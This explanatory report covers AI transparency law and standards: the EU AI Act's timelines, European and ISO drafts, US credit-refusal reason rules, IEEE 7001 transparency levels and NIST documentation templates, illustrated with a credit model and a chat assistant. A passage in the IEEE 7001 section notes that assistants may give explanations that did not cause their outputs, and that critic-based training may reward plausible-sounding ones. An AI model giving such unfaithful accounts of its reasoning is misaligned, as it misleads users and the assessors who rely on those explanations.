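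Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, resist relying on it too much, and override or stop it. A loan officer who sees only "571, decline" from the credit model can hardly do this.

Of the four, Article 50 is the main one for the chat assistant. It applies to certain systems whether or not they are high-risk. The software company must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. It must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way, with some exceptions. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and some AI-generated texts published on matters of public interest. Article 50 does not entitle a user to know why the assistant recommended a tax form or declined a request.

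Article 86 entitles people, such as loan applicants, to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Loan applicants send the request to the lender, even if a supplier built the model, so the lender needs a contract that requires the supplier to provide the necessary information.

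### The dates after the omnibus

The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the standards were late. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, days before the old deadline.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 50, in general | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50(2), marking by generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
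| Articles 13 and 14, for systems listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14, for AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The software company therefore already has duties. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act's transparency rules in August, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The lender has another year to prepare for Articles 13 and 14. Cooley, a law firm, advises companies to keep preparing because several other obligations and the enforcement bodies are already in place.

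The date from which Article 86 applies is less clear. The omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rights it gives concern "high-risk" systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk was postponed. A lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027. The applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the systems listed in Annex III. The lender's argument seems somewhat stronger, but a court would have to decide.

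The Act also has a grace period for high-risk systems lawfully put on the market before the relevant date. It applies to their operators only once the design changes significantly. Taken literally, this covers Article 86 too, so an applicant declined in 2029 by an unchanged 2026 model might have no claim under it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Private lenders have no such deadline, which gives them a reason to launch a model early and leave it unchanged. A lender that rebuilds its model with new inputs should expect to lose the exemption.

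### The European drafts in late 2026

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026. By then the EU had cited one standard, and the rest were still in development.

| Document | Subject | Matching article | Stage |
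|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Published; cited in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Draft, sent for enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Draft, at enquiry by June 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | Draft, still in development |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | Draft; German enquiry ended on 7 October 2026 |

The letters "prEN" mark a draft European standard. At the enquiry stage, national standards bodies consult on the draft and vote. A lender can use these drafts for planning, but none creates a presumption of conformity yet.

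EN 18286 is the exception. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists its legal effect as starting on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it in an implementing decision. The standard covers how a provider organises its quality management, so following it does not create a presumption that a model is transparent or that anyone can oversee it. Even a presumption of conformity with Article 17 is a little uncertain, because the Commission's request describes the presumption in terms of Articles 9 to 15.

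prEN 18228 is the draft closest to the lender's work in section 2. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the enquiry text, takes its approach from product safety and covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft does not specify acceptable levels. So a provider would still have to choose how many wrongly declined applicants to tolerate, though it would have to justify the number by the harm to them rather than the cost to itself.

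The draft also lists prEN 18229-1 as a normative reference, so some of that document's content forms part of the draft's own requirements. It cites part 1 under the title "Logging, transparency and human oversight", but each of those subjects now has its own part. Anyone working from the May text should check which part is meant.

Part 1 supports Article 12, on record-keeping. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, describes it as the European counterpart of ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging that was also close to completion. The international standard supplies the technical foundation, and the European one connects it to the Act.

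Part 2 matters most for explanations, and its status is the least clear. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists part 2's scope as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on transparency, mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. That scope fits Article 13, which requires providers to inform deployers. It would be risky to assume that part 2 will also cover what a lender should write to an applicant under Article 86.

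Part 3 went to enquiry later than part 1. DIN, the German standards institute, published its edition on 7 August and took comments for two months (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a decision under which a draft AI standard can skip the formal vote if its enquiry is positive. The committee then addresses the comments in the next version. Companies may get a usable standard sooner, but they should budget for a second edition that fixes problems reviewers had already found in the first.

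On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to make the development of these standards more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 is not enough

ISO/IEC 42001 became a European standard in 2026, so it is easy to mistake for a harmonised one, but it has not been cited in the Official Journal under the AI Act. Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that it is not part of the harmonised set, and that the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that it was not fully aligned with the Act.

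Part of the mismatch is that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate applies to the organisation, whereas Articles 13 and 14 set requirements for each high-risk system. A provider cannot use a statement of applicability to exclude Article 13. The standard also starts from the organisation's own objectives, while prEN 18228 expressly does not cover "managing risk faced by organizations".

A certified lender can still use its impact assessment, logs and technical documentation as evidence under the Act, but it has to match them to the Act's articles one by one.

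### The reasons an American lender must give

The United States has no general counterpart to the AI Act, but lenders have had to explain credit refusals since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, apply whether a person or a model makes the decision. A lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify a consumer of a refusal. The notice must include either the specific reasons or a statement that the applicant can ask for them within 60 days.

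Regulation B requires the *principal* reasons. A lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score, so "You scored 571 and needed 600" is not enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored.

In TS 6254's terms, this rule requires a rationale. The letter about debts would be acceptable, but the one about four months in a job would break the rule. A lender therefore can't use a model so opaque that nobody can identify the real reasons for its decisions. This is closer to a requirement on the model itself than almost anything in NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001.

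The commentary does not require a particular method of selecting reasons, but it gives examples. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose those people lose, on average, 20 points for debts and 10 for a short credit history. An applicant who lost 55 and 14 is 35 points worse on debts and 4 worse on history, so debts rank first among the reasons.

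The letter from section 2, which names only the largest deduction, works for her but not for everyone. Another applicant might lose 30 points for debts and 25 for a missed payment, and score 585. He would have passed if either deduction were removed, so a letter that mentions only his debts probably omits a principal reason. The commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, so the lender can include both.

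In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, stated that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a 2023 circular, it warned lenders not to choose the closest item on its sample checklist if that item does not reflect the real reason. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check the current status of both circulars before citing them. Their status makes little difference to the basic duty, which comes from the statute, Regulation B and the official commentary.

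### State laws that name NIST or ISO

Colorado's 2024 AI act is the best-known state law that refers to these standards. As passed, it named NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks for judging whether a deployer's risk management was reasonable. It also gave a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation and otherwise complied with either one or an equivalent. In 2025, after failing to agree on a rewrite, the legislature postponed the act's effective date to 30 June 2026. The 2024 wording may no longer apply, so anyone whose policy quotes it should check the current statute.

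Texas passed a narrower law in 2025, in force since January 2026. It gives a company a defence if the company both discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. Montana's 2025 law on critical infrastructure controlled by AI requires deployers to consider NIST's framework, ISO's standard or a similar one when they write a risk management policy.

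These laws give a company a reason to keep good records, but none of them turns NIST's outcomes into a list of duties. A company will find it difficult to prove that it "substantially complies" with a framework that sets no minimum. A December 2025 executive order also directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but it makes these defences less reliable for long-term planning.

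### What the declined applicant can demand

The applicant's score of 571 rested on a loan she had already repaid. In the United States, the lender has to tell her either that her debts were too high for her income or that she can ask for the reason. It does not have to print the debt figure, reveal the formula or have a person reconsider the decision. But if the figure came from a credit bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles her to the bureau's name, a free copy of her report so that she can find the repaid loan, and a chance to dispute the error.

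In the EU, older laws currently protect her better than the AI Act does. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets her request the personal data the lender holds, normally within a month, and have errors corrected. Because the lender automatically declines every applicant who scores under 600, she can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved, have a person intervene, and contest the decision.

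The EU's Court of Justice explained what that information must include in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a woman refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and giving only a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that showing how different data would have changed the result could be enough. In this case, the company could write that if it had deducted 10 points for debts instead of 55, she would have scored 616 and passed.

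The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive gives loan applicants a right to an explanation and a human review when a lender's assessment involves automated processing. Its rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026 through national laws, so the details depend on where the applicant lives. The directive's rules also matter when a loan officer makes the final decision, because the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not apply in that case. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it may add little for the applicant even after 2027.

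The American applicant therefore gets a short reason with little effort, while the European applicant can get more but usually has to ask. A lender in both markets could use one letter that lists every principal reason with the figures behind it and explains how to correct an error and request human review of the decision.

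## Setting a transparency level for each audience with IEEE 7001

The lender's letter gives applicants the reasons for a refusal, but a loan officer, a regulator and a lawyer each need different information about the credit model. IEEE 7001-2021 defines separate levels of transparency, from 0 to 5, for each such audience. An assessor gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a system has the property that a level requires.

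*IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022) sets out the levels. IEEE published it in March 2022, although the standard's number includes 2021. *IEEE P7001*, an earlier article on the draft by many of the same people, explains their reasoning.

### How the drafters made transparency testable

No instrument can measure transparency the way a meter measures a robot's energy consumption, so the drafters looked at what people can find out. After an accident, for example, an investigator may be unable to discover any cause, or may have a detailed timeline of events. The drafters set thresholds between those extremes and tied each one to a property that a system demonstrably has or lacks, such as a data log.

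IEEE 7001 defines transparency levels for five groups: users, the general public (including bystanders), safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. The groups are independent, so a system can score high for one and low for another. Level 1 generally covers what a well-designed system in 2021 already had or could easily add. The drafters deliberately set level 2 and above beyond normal practice, and some of the higher levels depended on research still under way.

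### The levels for users

The article shortens the user levels and words them for robots only. Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024) quote the levels from a later draft, dated August 2021, in *Mind The Gap*, a study of how designers respond to the standard. They report that the published text contains no significant changes relevant to their work, so their wording is the better guide to the standard.

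| Level | Article, for robots | August 2021 draft, for all autonomous systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Little or no transparency |
| 1 | A user manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | Accessible information, with scenarios and general principles of operation |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | Interactive training material |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A way to get a brief, immediate explanation of the latest activity |
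| 4 | A "what would you do if … ?" function | A way to get a brief, immediate explanation of the activity in a given situation |
| 5 | Not defined | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context |

For the credit model, level 1 could be a web page explaining that everyone starts at 640 points and that the lender declines scores under 600, with a few invented applicants as examples. At level 2, people could change an invented applicant's debts and see how the score changes. Level 3 concerns real decisions, so a declined applicant could press a button and read that she lost 55 points for her debts. At level 4, she could ask what her score would be if she paid some of them off. Level 5 might be a commentary that runs alongside the application form and gives more detail to people who seem to need it.

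The user levels are not cumulative, so a designer can provide an interactive guide instead of a manual, or a "why" function without either. A user score therefore has to be a list, such as "1, 3", because a buyer could not tell from "level 3" alone whether the system has a manual.

Besides adding level 5, the later wording no longer requires a manual, and it requires explanations at levels 3 and 4 to be brief and immediate. The definition of transparency also changed slightly, from "honest" to "truthful" information, with advice against framing true statements misleadingly. The lender's letter about four months in a job would go against that advice, even though every sentence in it was true.

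### The levels for everyone else

The standard has five levels for each group, but the article describes level 5 only for investigators. For the other three groups, the table shows the highest level the article describes.

| Group | Level 1 | Highest level in the article |
|---|---|---|
| General public | The system identifies itself as an autonomous system | Level 2: people can see where the sensors are and find out what data the system stores and why |
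| Safety certifiers | Documents show how the maker verified and validated the system, and include a technical specification | Level 3: certifiers also get a high-level model or simulation |
| Accident investigators | A device records the situation around the robot before and during an accident | Level 5: investigators get tools to visualise the robot's data log |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | The maker has a certified quality management system | Level 4: the maker keeps complete audit trails for quality management, ethical risk assessment and ethical governance |

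Verification checks whether the maker built the system correctly, and validation checks whether it is the right system for the job. According to the article, certifiers may need more than a simulation, including the source code and everything required to repeat the tests. For a system that learns, that includes details of the training data's contents and origin.

The levels for investigators are cumulative. Level 2 adds a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's outputs. Level 3 adds the robot's high-level decisions and requires the log to follow an existing open or industry standard. Level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions. To show why reasons matter, IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* gives the example of driverless cars whose simple event recorders showed investigators what went wrong but not why.

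### Specifying before building and assessing afterwards

The standard has two procedures. In a System Transparency Specification (STS), a company decides before or during design which levels its product needs for each group. In a System Transparency Assessment (STA), someone examines an existing system and records which levels it reaches, with the evidence for each.

The article illustrates an STS with nextVac, a fictional company designing a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals and care homes. The STS requires levels 1 and 2 for users and the public, level 3 for certifiers and investigators, and level 4 for lawyers. It also explains why it omits some levels. The cleaner has few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds, so nextVac sees no need for a "why" function. Because the STS records this reason, a later designer who adds more complicated behaviours will know that it no longer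 holds.

The example of an STA is RoboTED, an invented teddy bear with Wi-Fi, a chatbot, cameras for eyes and motorised limbs. An ethical risk assessment, which looks for psychological and social harms as well as physical ones, had already found that a child might become addicted to the bear or believe that it cares for them. It had also found that RoboTED kept no log, so nobody could have investigated an accident. The STA assumes that the makers have since added a recorder, and gives these scores:

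- **Users: 1 and 2.** Parents get a manual that covers the risks, and parents and children get an interactive online guide.
- **General public: 1.** The bear announces that it is a robot when it starts up or wakes.
- **Safety certifiers: 2.** It has a certificate under a European standard for electric toys, and certifiers can see how the makers validated it.
- **Accident investigators: 2.** It has the data log.
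- **Lawyers and expert witnesses: 2.** They can obtain the ethical risk assessment.

RoboTED can hold a conversation, but the article does not give it level 3 for users, so being able to talk is evidently not enough to count as a "why" function.

The article recommends choosing levels through an ethical risk assessment, and names the British standard BS 8611 as one method. IEEE 7001 sets a very low minimum, because a system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group. A chat assistant could comply only by telling users it is an AI. The article says a bare claim of compliance would be misleading and that a company should report the whole STA, so a buyer should ask for the scores for all five groups.

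### A specification for the credit model

An appendix to the standard covers a case much like the lender's. Schor and colleagues describe how a loans company in the example asks the supplier of its credit scoring system to explain decisions better. The recommended levels for loan applicants are 1 to 3. The appendix counts applicants as end users, a point that NIST's definition of transparency left unclear. The standard's definition of a user includes people who interact with a system only briefly and people who use it every day, so the lender's loan officers are users as well. The lender specifies the officers' needs separately because they differ enough from the applicants'.

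Suppose the lender is planning a new release of the software around the model. It writes an STS for that release and then assesses the current release, which already includes the new decline letter and the stored inputs from section 2. The scores below are hypothetical.

| Group | Required | Achieved | Component needed to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users: applicants | 1, 3, 4 | None | A web page on how scoring works; a "why did you do that?" function; a "what if" calculator |
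| Users: loan officers | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | Practice cases with invented applicants; the "why" function on the officer's screen |
| General public | 2 | 1 | A public notice of what data the lender stores and why |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | 2 | None |
| Investigators | 4 | 2 | An event recorder that stores the deductions behind each score, in a standard format |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 4 | 3 | A history of every change to the points rules, with who approved it |

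The applicants' score is below level 3 because that level requires an immediate explanation, and the letter arrives by post some days later. The score seems harsh, since the letter gives the largest deduction and the figure behind it, which lets people catch errors, but a yes-or-no test gives no partial credit. The lender should keep the letter even with the new online function, because not every applicant will go online to use it, and because American law requires a notice that either gives the reasons or offers to provide them.

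Unlike the appendix, the lender requires level 4 for applicants and omits level 2. Most people apply once and have no reason to train on the system, but a declined applicant needs to know what would change the result. Similarly, a product manager in finance who saw the credit case with level 1 told Schor and colleagues that it lacked any next steps for improving a score.

A credit model's data can include bystanders who never applied for credit. If an applicant shares a bank account with her partner, the lender may store the partner's spending too. The notice for the public should therefore cover people who never applied. A carelessly designed "why" function could also reveal the partner's debts to the applicant. The article identifies the same conflict with privacy in RoboTED, whose explanations might disclose personal information about the child.

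Nobody certifies a credit model as safe the way they certify a toy, so the lender puts its regulator's examiners in the certifiers' group. The examiners can already read the technical file, which describes the model and how the lender tested it. The lender records that it does not need the level 3 simulation, because an examiner can calculate any score by hand from the formula.

For investigators, a wrongly declined application is the equivalent of an accident. The lender already stores the inputs, the officers' commands and the results, which is enough for level 2. Adding the deductions would give it the most useful part of level 4. But if it kept its own file format, it would stay at level 2, because the levels are cumulative and level 3 requires a standard format.

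The engineers should build the recorder first, because both versions of the "why" function in the table need the deductions it stores. The same record then serves the applicant, the loan officer and the investigator, with much less detail for the applicant.

### What designers made of the levels

Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 designers, including developers and managers, and interviewed 22 of them in late 2021. Each interviewee considered one of the first three user levels in one of two cases from the standard, credit scoring or online video moderation. Four found the level appropriate, and half found it appropriate only under certain conditions. Everyone given the credit case thought their level was incomplete, unrealistic or wrong for the setting.

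The survey also casts doubt on whether each level is harder to provide than the one before, as intended. Half of respondents called level 2 difficult to provide, compared with just over a third for level 3 and about four in five for level 5. The dip at level 3 makes some sense for software, where a "why" button can be less work to build than a training course.

The samples were small and recruited largely through the lead author's networks in Europe, and only three or four people saw each combination of level and case. The study also did not ask loan applicants what they wanted. It still gives reason to doubt that engineers can build from the levels alone. The standard's scope, as quoted in OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, excludes advice on how to design transparency into a system. The lender's specification has to supply what the levels leave out, such as which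 deductions the "why" function shows and in what words.

### Does having the feature mean that anyone understands it?

An assessor can confirm that the lender has a "why" button without finding out whether applicants understand the answer. One engineer whom Schor and colleagues interviewed had trouble even with level 1. He said he could not judge whether he had provided "accessible information" without knowing who the users were, what they needed to know and whether they had disabilities. He also imagined a malicious colleague who had several true reasons for declining a loan and chose to show the most offensive one.

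The drafters chose to test whether an explanation is present, rather than whether people understand it, because the requirements had to be general enough for every autonomous system and precise enough for a yes-or-no answer, and comprehension varies from person to person. Their definition of transparency still requires a form that is meaningful to the stakeholder, so a strict assessor could refuse to credit an explanation that nobody can follow. They also list as an open problem that explanations can make people overconfident in a model, which a test of presence would not detect.

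Measuring understanding requires an experiment, such as the one in the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Credit where credit is due* (2025). Its main measure was how many of five AI-assisted credit decisions each participant judged correctly. A lender could add a target of that kind to its STS, but IEEE 7001 does not require one.

### Neural networks and chat assistants

*IEEE P7001* reports that several of the higher levels need techniques that were not ready in 2021, including "why" and "what if" answers for non-experts and the verification of systems that learn. The August draft judged every level technically feasible. For neural networks the article seems more accurate, though some functions are harder to provide than others. If the lender replaced its points system with a neural network, the "what if" calculator would still work, because it only has to run the model again with different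 figures. The "why" function would be much harder to provide, since the network has no list of deductions to look up.

The drafters argue that an assessment is still worthwhile, and perhaps most worthwhile, when it exposes gaps. If a neural credit model scores "1, 4" for applicants, the score records what the model lacks, and a lender can weigh that against any gain in accuracy. This is a fair defence of the scores as a description, but it doesn't help an organisation that has promised a customer level 3 and can't build it.

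Chat assistants raise the opposite problem because they seem to pass too easily. IEEE published the standard months before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Its scope includes chatbots and the data used to train them, but the article describes the "why" function as one that most robots lacked. Today's assistants will answer "why did you recommend that form?" at once and in plain language. As section 1 showed, the answer may be a justification that had no influence on the recommendation. An assessor who only looks for the feature would give the assistant level 3, but the definition requires truthful information relevant to the causes, so assessors should withhold that level until someone has evidence that the answers are accurate.

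Training a model to explain itself does not remove the difficulty. *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution* (2025) describes how Duan and colleagues had trained a model that handles both images and text to explain robot failures in words. It also describes other work in which a human or model critic judges the explanations so that they improve. If the critic cannot see what caused the behaviour, the training may reward explanations that merely sound right.

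The user levels may also leave out information that people want about a chat assistant. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith et al. (2026) offered survey participants a choice that included a generative AI tool's instructions, its training data, independent audits, a way to report a wrong answer, and the answer alone. IEEE 7001 would direct information about training data and audits mainly to certifiers and lawyers. Singapore's IMDA has written guidance for this kind of product, *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots*, which covers the information that consumers find relevant and how to present it clearly and in time. The software company could use it to decide what levels 1 and 2 should contain.

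The drafters expected the standard to need additions. They chose not to plan for distant possibilities such as artificial general intelligence, which they said a later edition could address. They also hoped others would write more precise versions for particular fields, numbered 7001.1, 7001.2 and so on. The catalogue entry for the original standard, IEEE (2021), lists no amendments or corrections.

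### Use in practice

Published assessments of real products seem to be rare. RoboTED and nextVac are fictional, and the OECD catalogue lists no use cases for the standard. *Evaluating Transparency in the Development of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a 2025 review of 28 studies, found that 19 referred to legal or ethical frameworks but that few traced their work to specific obligations. Companies may be using IEEE 7001 privately, and a lender has little reason to publish a table that shows its gaps. Without published scores, though, the lender cannot tell whether "1, 3, 4" is ambitious or ordinary for a credit model. Assessors also have no shared examples to help them agree on whether a letter that arrives on the third day is immediate enough.

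## Writing the documentation and designing the logs

An IEEE 7001 specification establishes that users need a manual and investigators need an event recorder, but not what either should contain. ISO/IEC 42001 has controls on documentation and logs, but also leaves their content to the organisation. For documentation, which describes how a system generally behaves, the organisation can use ISO/IEC 12792 and templates that NIST drafted in 2026. For logs, which record what the system did on a particular occasion, it can use ISO/IEC 24970 and the European draft prEN 18229-1.

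### The four levels of ISO/IEC 12792

ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), the catalogue numbered 12792, has four levels.

| Level | Main items | Example for the chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Effects on society, including labour practices and consumer needs; effects on the environment | The working conditions of the people who rated its answers |
| System | Organisational processes; uses and limits; inputs, outputs, logging and components; quality and performance | What the assistant does when its web search fails |
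| Model | Type of technology, algorithm and hyperparameters (settings that developers choose before training); dependence on other models; data used; correctness | Which language model writes the answers |
| Dataset | Provenance, properties, biases and limitations, preparation, maintenance | The date of the newest tax guidance in the training data |

One fact often has consequences at several levels. Suppose the credit model's dataset includes few first-time borrowers. The model's scores are then less accurate for them, so the lender's software sends their applications to a loan officer. Someone who read only the dataset's documentation would learn about the gap in the data but not about the loan officer's review. The documentation for the dataset, the model and the system should therefore refer to one another.

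The system level includes intended purposes, capabilities, functional limitations, recommended uses and precluded uses. For the credit model, the intended purpose might be to score applications for personal loans of up to $20,000. The weak scores for first-time borrowers are a functional limitation. A precluded use might be screening tenants.

Limitations and precluded uses are easy to confuse, so readers need them listed separately. A limitation is something the system does badly, but a provider can preclude a use that the system would handle quite well. The lender's score might predict fairly accurately who will pay rent on time, and the lender could still forbid landlords to use it. Both items should be specific. A loan officer who reads "unreliable for applicants with less than twelve months of credit history" knows which files to check by hand, but cannot act on "not suitable for all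 applicants."

No reader needs every item. ISO/IEC devotes a clause to how needs vary with the stakeholder and the system's context, and an annex gives examples of stakeholder roles. The introduction mentions a customer deciding whether a system suits their situation and an auditor assessing whether it meets requirements. These examples suggest that writers can choose what to include by writing down the decision each reader faces and picking the items that could change it.

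An applicant deciding whether to dispute a refusal needs to know which inputs the model uses and whom to contact. A loan officer deciding whether to overrule a score needs to know the model's functional limitations. A regulator's examiner judging whether the model treats people lawfully needs to know where the data came from, what biases it has, and what testing found. Details of the model's computing hardware probably wouldn't change any of these decisions, so the lender can leave them out of all three documents.

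The choice also needs revisiting. ISO/IEC points to concept drift, a change in the relationship between a model's inputs and outputs. For example, if interest rates rise sharply, people with the same debts may default more often, and an accuracy statement about the credit model that was true in spring could be wrong by autumn.

ISO/IEC 12792 is also a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025, but, like EN ISO/IEC 42001, it creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

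### NIST's templates for public documentation

Companies working from a catalogue still design their own documents, which makes products hard to compare. NIST is trying to speed up the development of standards through its Zero Drafts project, announced in March 2025. NIST collects comments on a topic, writes as complete a draft as possible, and submits it to a standards body as a proposal. The pilot covers documentation and testing.

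NIST published the documentation draft, the project's first full draft, as NIST AI 300-1 in July 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). NIST took comments until 16 September. It plans to submit the final text to the committee that represents the United States in SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, where it expects to be one of many contributors. The fields below may therefore change twice, first in NIST's revision and again in SC 42.

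*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) provides two voluntary templates, one for datasets and one for models. The draft also contains default profiles, which add detailed subfields and set higher expectations for the developer. The table shows the main fields for a model.

| Field | Base template | Default profile |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Required | Required |
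| Intended use | Optional | Recommended |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional | Required if outsiders can access the model under specific terms; otherwise recommended |
| Design | Optional | Recommended |
| Training | Optional | Recommended |
| Evaluation | Optional | Recommended |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Recommended |
| Governance | Recommended | Recommended |

A page that only identifies a model can therefore conform to the base template. Anyone who claims conformity has to state whether they mean the base template or a particular profile, and a buyer should look for that statement first.

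The default profile for datasets is stricter. Developers have to describe what a dataset contains and how they built it, disclose any personal information they know it includes, and report how they checked that the data suit the intended task. If people have publicly traced harm to the dataset or to similar ones, developers also have to include a risk analysis.

For models, the default profile recommends describing limitations if the developer knows of a use that people are likely to attempt and for which the model is technically ill suited. Describing out-of-scope uses is optional, which is a little surprising because Amironesei and Dunietz note that stating such a use can reduce the risk of someone trying it by accident. The explainability field covers efforts to make the model's outputs understandable to people, including helping them reason about how different inputs would have changed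 the result. It is also optional, so a developer can leave it blank and still conform.

Two further rules make documents easier to compare. First, each field must contain or refer to all the information that matches it, and nothing irrelevant. A developer who reports test results in a press release, for example, can't leave the "Evaluation" field empty. Second, anyone may write a profile for a particular sector or region, but it may only add to the base template's requirements. An association of lenders could write one that requires documentation for credit models to state their limitations and out-of-scope uses.

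Amironesei and Dunietz's draft recommends that specialists summarise their own work as they do it, rather than leaving the writing until the end or to one person. A "documentarian" coordinates them and raises questions. For the credit model, the engineer who decided to exclude applicants with foreign addresses from the data can explain that choice in a sentence when making it, while a technical writer who finds the gap two years later may have nobody to ask.

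### The comments on the 2025 outline

NIST first published a plan for the templates in September 2025. Its *Extended Outline* (2025) recommended that organisations provide every main field, and excluded documentation of whole systems. NIST reasoned that system documentation would have to cover architecture, interactions between models and many different goals, and that researchers had studied it less.

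The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US civil society group, objected to that exclusion. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, CDT argued that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact, including user interfaces and third-party software. CDT had found several research frameworks for documenting systems, and wanted NIST to state that system documentation would be a focus of future work.

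The chat assistant illustrates CDT's point. Besides a language model, it has a search tool, a set of standing instructions from the company and a filter that blocks some answers. If the filter blocks an answer, a document could describe the model perfectly and still not help the user find out why.

NIST left systems out of the 2026 draft. Amironesei and Dunietz define a model as its architecture and parameters alone, which excludes filters, and they leave system documentation to future work without giving a date. They cite a shortage of literature, which is hard to reconcile with the frameworks CDT found. Their stronger reason is that NIST saw no principled way to include some components, such as filters, without including the whole system. But a reader of the finished document will still know less about the product than about the model inside it. A company that publishes NIST's template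 for its chat assistant should add a page of system-level items from ISO/IEC 12792.

CDT had more success with its other requests. It wanted the templates to distinguish data for pretraining, fine-tuning and evaluation, and the default profile now recommends identifying the stage at which developers used each dataset. It also wanted more emphasis on governance. The draft adds a governance field to the dataset template and recommends that developers complete it for both datasets and models.

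Business groups mostly wanted NIST to ask for less. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) praised the outline's flexibility but called for less prescriptive language. It recommended dropping algorithm types, parameter counts and hyperparameters from the outline. It also warned that detailed documentation of training data could breach licences, invite lawsuits and help attackers. BSA (2025), a software industry association, asked for tiers of transparency and better protection of proprietary information.

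The Chamber got much of the flexibility it wanted, since most main fields in the draft's base template went from recommended to optional. All three technical details are still in the draft, but none is required. But NIST also added requirements where the outline had only recommendations, so a document can now fail to conform. Other commenters may have influenced these changes as much as the Chamber did.

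### Trade secrets, privacy and security

ISO/IEC 12792 has a clause on constraints that limit disclosure, and NIST treats disclosure as a trade-off. Amironesei and Dunietz use "judiciousness" to mean that a public document should contain only what is useful to its readers and appropriate to publish, and should leave out "private, proprietary, or legally impermissible information".

The term "legally impermissible" is narrower than the wording in the outline, where NIST recommended omitting "legally compromising" information. A company could have read the earlier wording as permission to leave out anything that might help someone sue it. The newer wording covers only information the company may not lawfully publish. Evidence that the credit model works badly for older applicants could be compromising for the lender, but publishing it would usually be lawful.

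If a developer cannot publicly identify a training dataset, the draft recommends describing the characteristics that readers are likely to need. A developer that cannot list its sources should still describe what kinds it used and how they came to be included, for example through a web crawl. These are sensible substitutes, but the recommendation to describe a dataset's characteristics applies only "to the extent consistent with" the developer's objectives, so the developer largely decides how much to reveal.

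A document can also conform even if its author doesn't list what was left out. If the risk analysis is missing, readers can't tell whether the developer did none or withheld it. A short note such as "We do not name this dataset because our licence forbids it" would remove this kind of doubt without revealing the withheld information.

A company's reason for withholding information should determine what it does instead. If the information is a trade secret, the company should usually still disclose it to a smaller audience. The lender may not want competitors to copy its points formula, but it can show the formula to an examiner in confidence and show each applicant the points deducted from her own score. For similar reasons, NIST expects documents for customers, partners and regulators to be fuller than public ones.

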